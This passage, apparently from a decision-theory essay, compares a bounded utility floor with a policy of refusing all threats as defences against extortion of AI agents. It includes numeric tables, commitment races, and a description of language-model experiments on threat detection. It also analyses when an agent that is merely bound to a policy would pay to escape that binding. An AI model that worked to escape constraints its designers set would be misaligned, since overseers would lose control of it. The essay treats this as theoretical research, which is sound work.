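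Another test from that discussion is to ask what paying would encourage. A blackmailer who is paid will look for more secrets, while a merchant who is paid will stock more goods. This test doesn't require knowing anyone's intentions, but it can give mixed results. When firefighters strike, the city and the union each accuse the other of endangering the public. Meeting the union's demands might encourage more strikes, but it might also encourage more people to become firefighters.

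Warnings are also a problem for a commitment to refuse threats. A bank that will repossess a house unless the owner pays the mortgage is giving a warning rather than a threat in Schelling's sense, because it would rather have the house than nothing. An agent that mistook this for a threat and refused to pay would lose its home without deterring anyone.

*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes an argument from Yudkowsky that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, because it could always behave like one. He adds that an agent gains from being able to respond to offers of trade, but not from being able to respond to threats. This is a good reason to refuse threats, but an agent that wants the benefits of trade has to distinguish offers from threats, which a rock never has to do because it never trades.

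Some extortion involves no threat. In another case from *Functional Decision Theory*, a homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000. He explains that he sent it because either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. Eve pays, because paying would be evidence that her house has no termites. Carl and Fiona refuse, because paying can't affect whether there are termites. A policy of refusing threats wouldn't help Eve, since the predictor never threatens to harm her. A floor would help only if it made her count the loss of the house's value as less than $1,000. The natural remedy is to change her decision rule, since that is what leads her to pay.

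Experiments with language models suggest how designers might build an agent that refuses threats. In the method that Oesterheld and colleagues used for surrogate goals, a model first decides whether a message contains the relevant kind of threat and, if not, responds as usual. The researchers checked for unwanted effects with pointless threats and with situations where money might burn without anyone threatening to burn it. This method had the fewest side effects, and they note that designers could easily extend it to make the agent give in less often to ordinary threats too. A refusal policy built this way would not change the agent's other behaviour if the model detected threats accurately.

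### Comparing the two

The following table compares a floor at −100 with a policy of refusing every threat.

| | Floor at −100 | Refusal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Need to recognize threats | None | Essential |
| Conduct when nobody makes a threat | Neglects some accidents, losing 0.9 a year | Unchanged, unless it mistakes a bargain for a threat |
| Response to a threatener that has already committed | Concedes up to 10 | Concedes nothing |
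| After a threatener has inflicted −1,000 | Would give up nothing to improve matters to −150 | Works to repair the harm as U recommends |
| When free to rewrite itself | Keeps the floor and may raise it | Keeps the policy if updateless, but tries to escape it if only bound |
| Harms worse than −100 | Counts them all as equal | Counts each at its full size |

Yudkowsky and Soares say that functional decision theory is, as far as they know, reflectively stable in "fair" problems, where outcomes depend on how an agent behaves and not on which theory it follows. Even after receiving the blackmail letter, Fiona does not want to become like Carl for a day, because a procedure that led her to do so would attract more blackmail. This claim of stability does not cover unfair problems, and a threatener might create one by punishing agents for adopting a refusal policy, as it might punish them for adopting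 a floor.

In the running example, an agent that refuses pays nothing but loses an average of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 for each threat it still receives. If threats came as often as before, it would lose 5 a year, the same as an agent that always paid. An agent with a floor at −100 loses 1.4 a year in total, so refusing is better than the floor only if it reduces the yearly chance of a threat from 0.05 to below 0.014, or 28% of its old level.

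This comparison favours the floor, because the figure of 1.4 assumes that every threatener knows about the floor and lowers its demand to 10. If a threatener ignores the floor and demands 100, the agent refuses and loses 100 on average by U, as a refuser would. The next table assumes that the same share of threateners ignores either change and that the rest respond fully.

| Share of threateners that ignore the change | Refuser's yearly loss | Yearly loss with a floor at −100 |
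|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 1.85 |
| 28% | 1.4 | 2.66 |
| 100% | 5 | 5.9 |

On these assumptions, refusal is always better. The floor is better only if threateners respond to it more readily than to a refusal policy, or if the refuser makes enough mistakes about what counts as a threat.

Threateners could well respond more readily to a floor than to a policy of refusing all threats. Suppose a threatener is 95% sure that a target has a refusal policy, and thinks that the target would otherwise pay up to 100. The threatener loses 2 on average when the target refuses, so a demand for 100 is worth 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 2 = 3.1 to it. It therefore makes the threat, and a true refuser loses 100 on average. If the threatener is instead 95% sure that the target has a floor at −100, it does better to demand 10, which the target will pay with or without a floor. A threatener must be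 about 98% sure of a refusal policy before it gives up the threat, but only about 88% sure of a floor before it reduces its demand to 10. When threateners are fairly confident but not certain, the floor protects the agent much better.

A refuser may also find it hard to make threateners that confident. Until someone threatens it, it behaves exactly like any other agent with values U, so its ordinary conduct gives no evidence of the policy. An agent with a floor gives some evidence of it by skipping some precautions, although another agent could imitate that.

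Misjudging what counts as a threat can also lead to large losses. Suppose the agent gains 50 a year from trade and wrongly rejects 2% of it as extortion. It loses 1 a year, so refusal beats a floor that loses it 1.4 only if its losses from the remaining threats are below 0.4. The yearly chance of a threat would have to fall below 0.004, or 8% of its old level. The agent also loses 1 a year if threateners can pass off one threat in five as a trade and extract 100 each time. That share would probably grow as threateners learned which disguises work.

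### Threateners with policies of their own

Refusal deters only threateners that consider the target's policy when choosing their own. DiGiovanni doubts that all of them would, since a threatener has the same reason as the target to commit regardless of the other side's policy.

According to *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, updateless agents can still get caught in commitment races if each starts out believing the other will probably back down. In a comment, Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it responds to whatever it learns as its earlier self would have wished. The author agreed, but replied that the agent must still decide beforehand whether its actions should depend on what it learns about the other side. The other side may exploit an agent whose actions do depend on this, but two agents whose actions don't may clash. Agents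 that start with different beliefs will decide differently, and the author knew of no convincing argument that highly intelligent agents would converge on compatible policies.

Another commenter suggested a compromise in which the agent takes account of everything it learns by reasoning but remains updateless about what it observes. It would then never have a reason to avoid thinking, which would remove one of the pressures towards hasty commitments. The author worried that some agents might still gain by exploiting those that adopted the compromise.

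The earlier formula shows how stubborn threateners could profit. In the running example, an updateless target does best to concede up to 20 if a fifth of threateners would threaten a known refuser anyway, and up to 50 if half would. Each stubborn threatener loses 2 on average when it meets a refusal, but together they raise the amount that any threatener can extract. An agent that refuses every threat on principle avoids this, but loses 100 on average to each stubborn threatener it meets.

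### Whether an updateless agent needs a bound

An updateless agent can act as if it had a floor whenever that is the best policy according to U. For example, it could concede up to 10 to any threat and refuse every larger demand, while still taking every precaution against accidents. If threateners responded as they would to a real floor at −100, the agent would lose 0.5 a year instead of 1.4. This policy has the same effect as a dormant floor, but the agent doesn't have to change its values or restore them when threats end.

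Such limited concessions make sense when threateners are between 88% and 98% sure of the agent's policy, because they would then demand 10 from this agent but 100 from one that refuses everything. If threateners can be more than 98% sure, the agent should refuse everything, because a threatener that can count on receiving 10 has no reason to stop making threats.

An updateless agent that reliably recognizes threats has little use for a bound as a deterrent, but it may still need one to compare policies. It ranks them by their expected U, and under the assumptions of de Blanc's theorem, no policy has a finite expected utility if U is unbounded. Following its earlier judgement doesn't help if it couldn't rank the policies then either. This is one reason to take seriously St. Jules's preference for bounded utility over precommitments, even though a commitment gives up less when it works.

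A bound can also reduce losses from threats that the agent fails to recognize. Suppose the agent refuses every threat it detects, but misses one threat in five because it is disguised as trade. In the running example, these undetected threats come in 1% of years and cause a loss of 100 each, an average of 1 a year. Adding a floor at −100 would reduce this average to 0.1, but it would add 0.9 a year in losses from neglected accidents, so the agent would gain nothing. The floor is worth adding only if more than one threat in five escapes detection.

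A much lower floor works better alongside refusal. As in the earlier example, a floor at −1,000 causes no distortion if the only worse harm is −100,000 and never happens by accident. If 1% of years bring a disguised threat of that harm, the floor would reduce the agent's yearly loss from 100 to 1. The agent would rely on its refusal policy against ordinary extortion, and on the floor only against threats of catastrophe that it failed to recognize as threats.

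The floor would do little about detected threats, since the agent refuses those anyway. If a threatener carried one out, the agent would still suffer the full loss as measured by U, unless the floor had led the threatener to choose a milder harm. But the floor would make the refusal easier to keep. Under a threat of −100,000, an agent that is only bound to refuse would sacrifice up to 10,000 to escape its binding. With a floor at −1,000 as well, it would sacrifice at most 100, so a weaker binding would hold it.

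Refusing threats can in turn help keep a floor where the designers put it. An agent with a floor at −100 has reason to raise it to −10 only if it has to concede in more than 4% of years. If it refuses all the threats it detects and concedes only to disguised ones, which come in 1% of years, leaving the floor at −100 serves its adopted values better.
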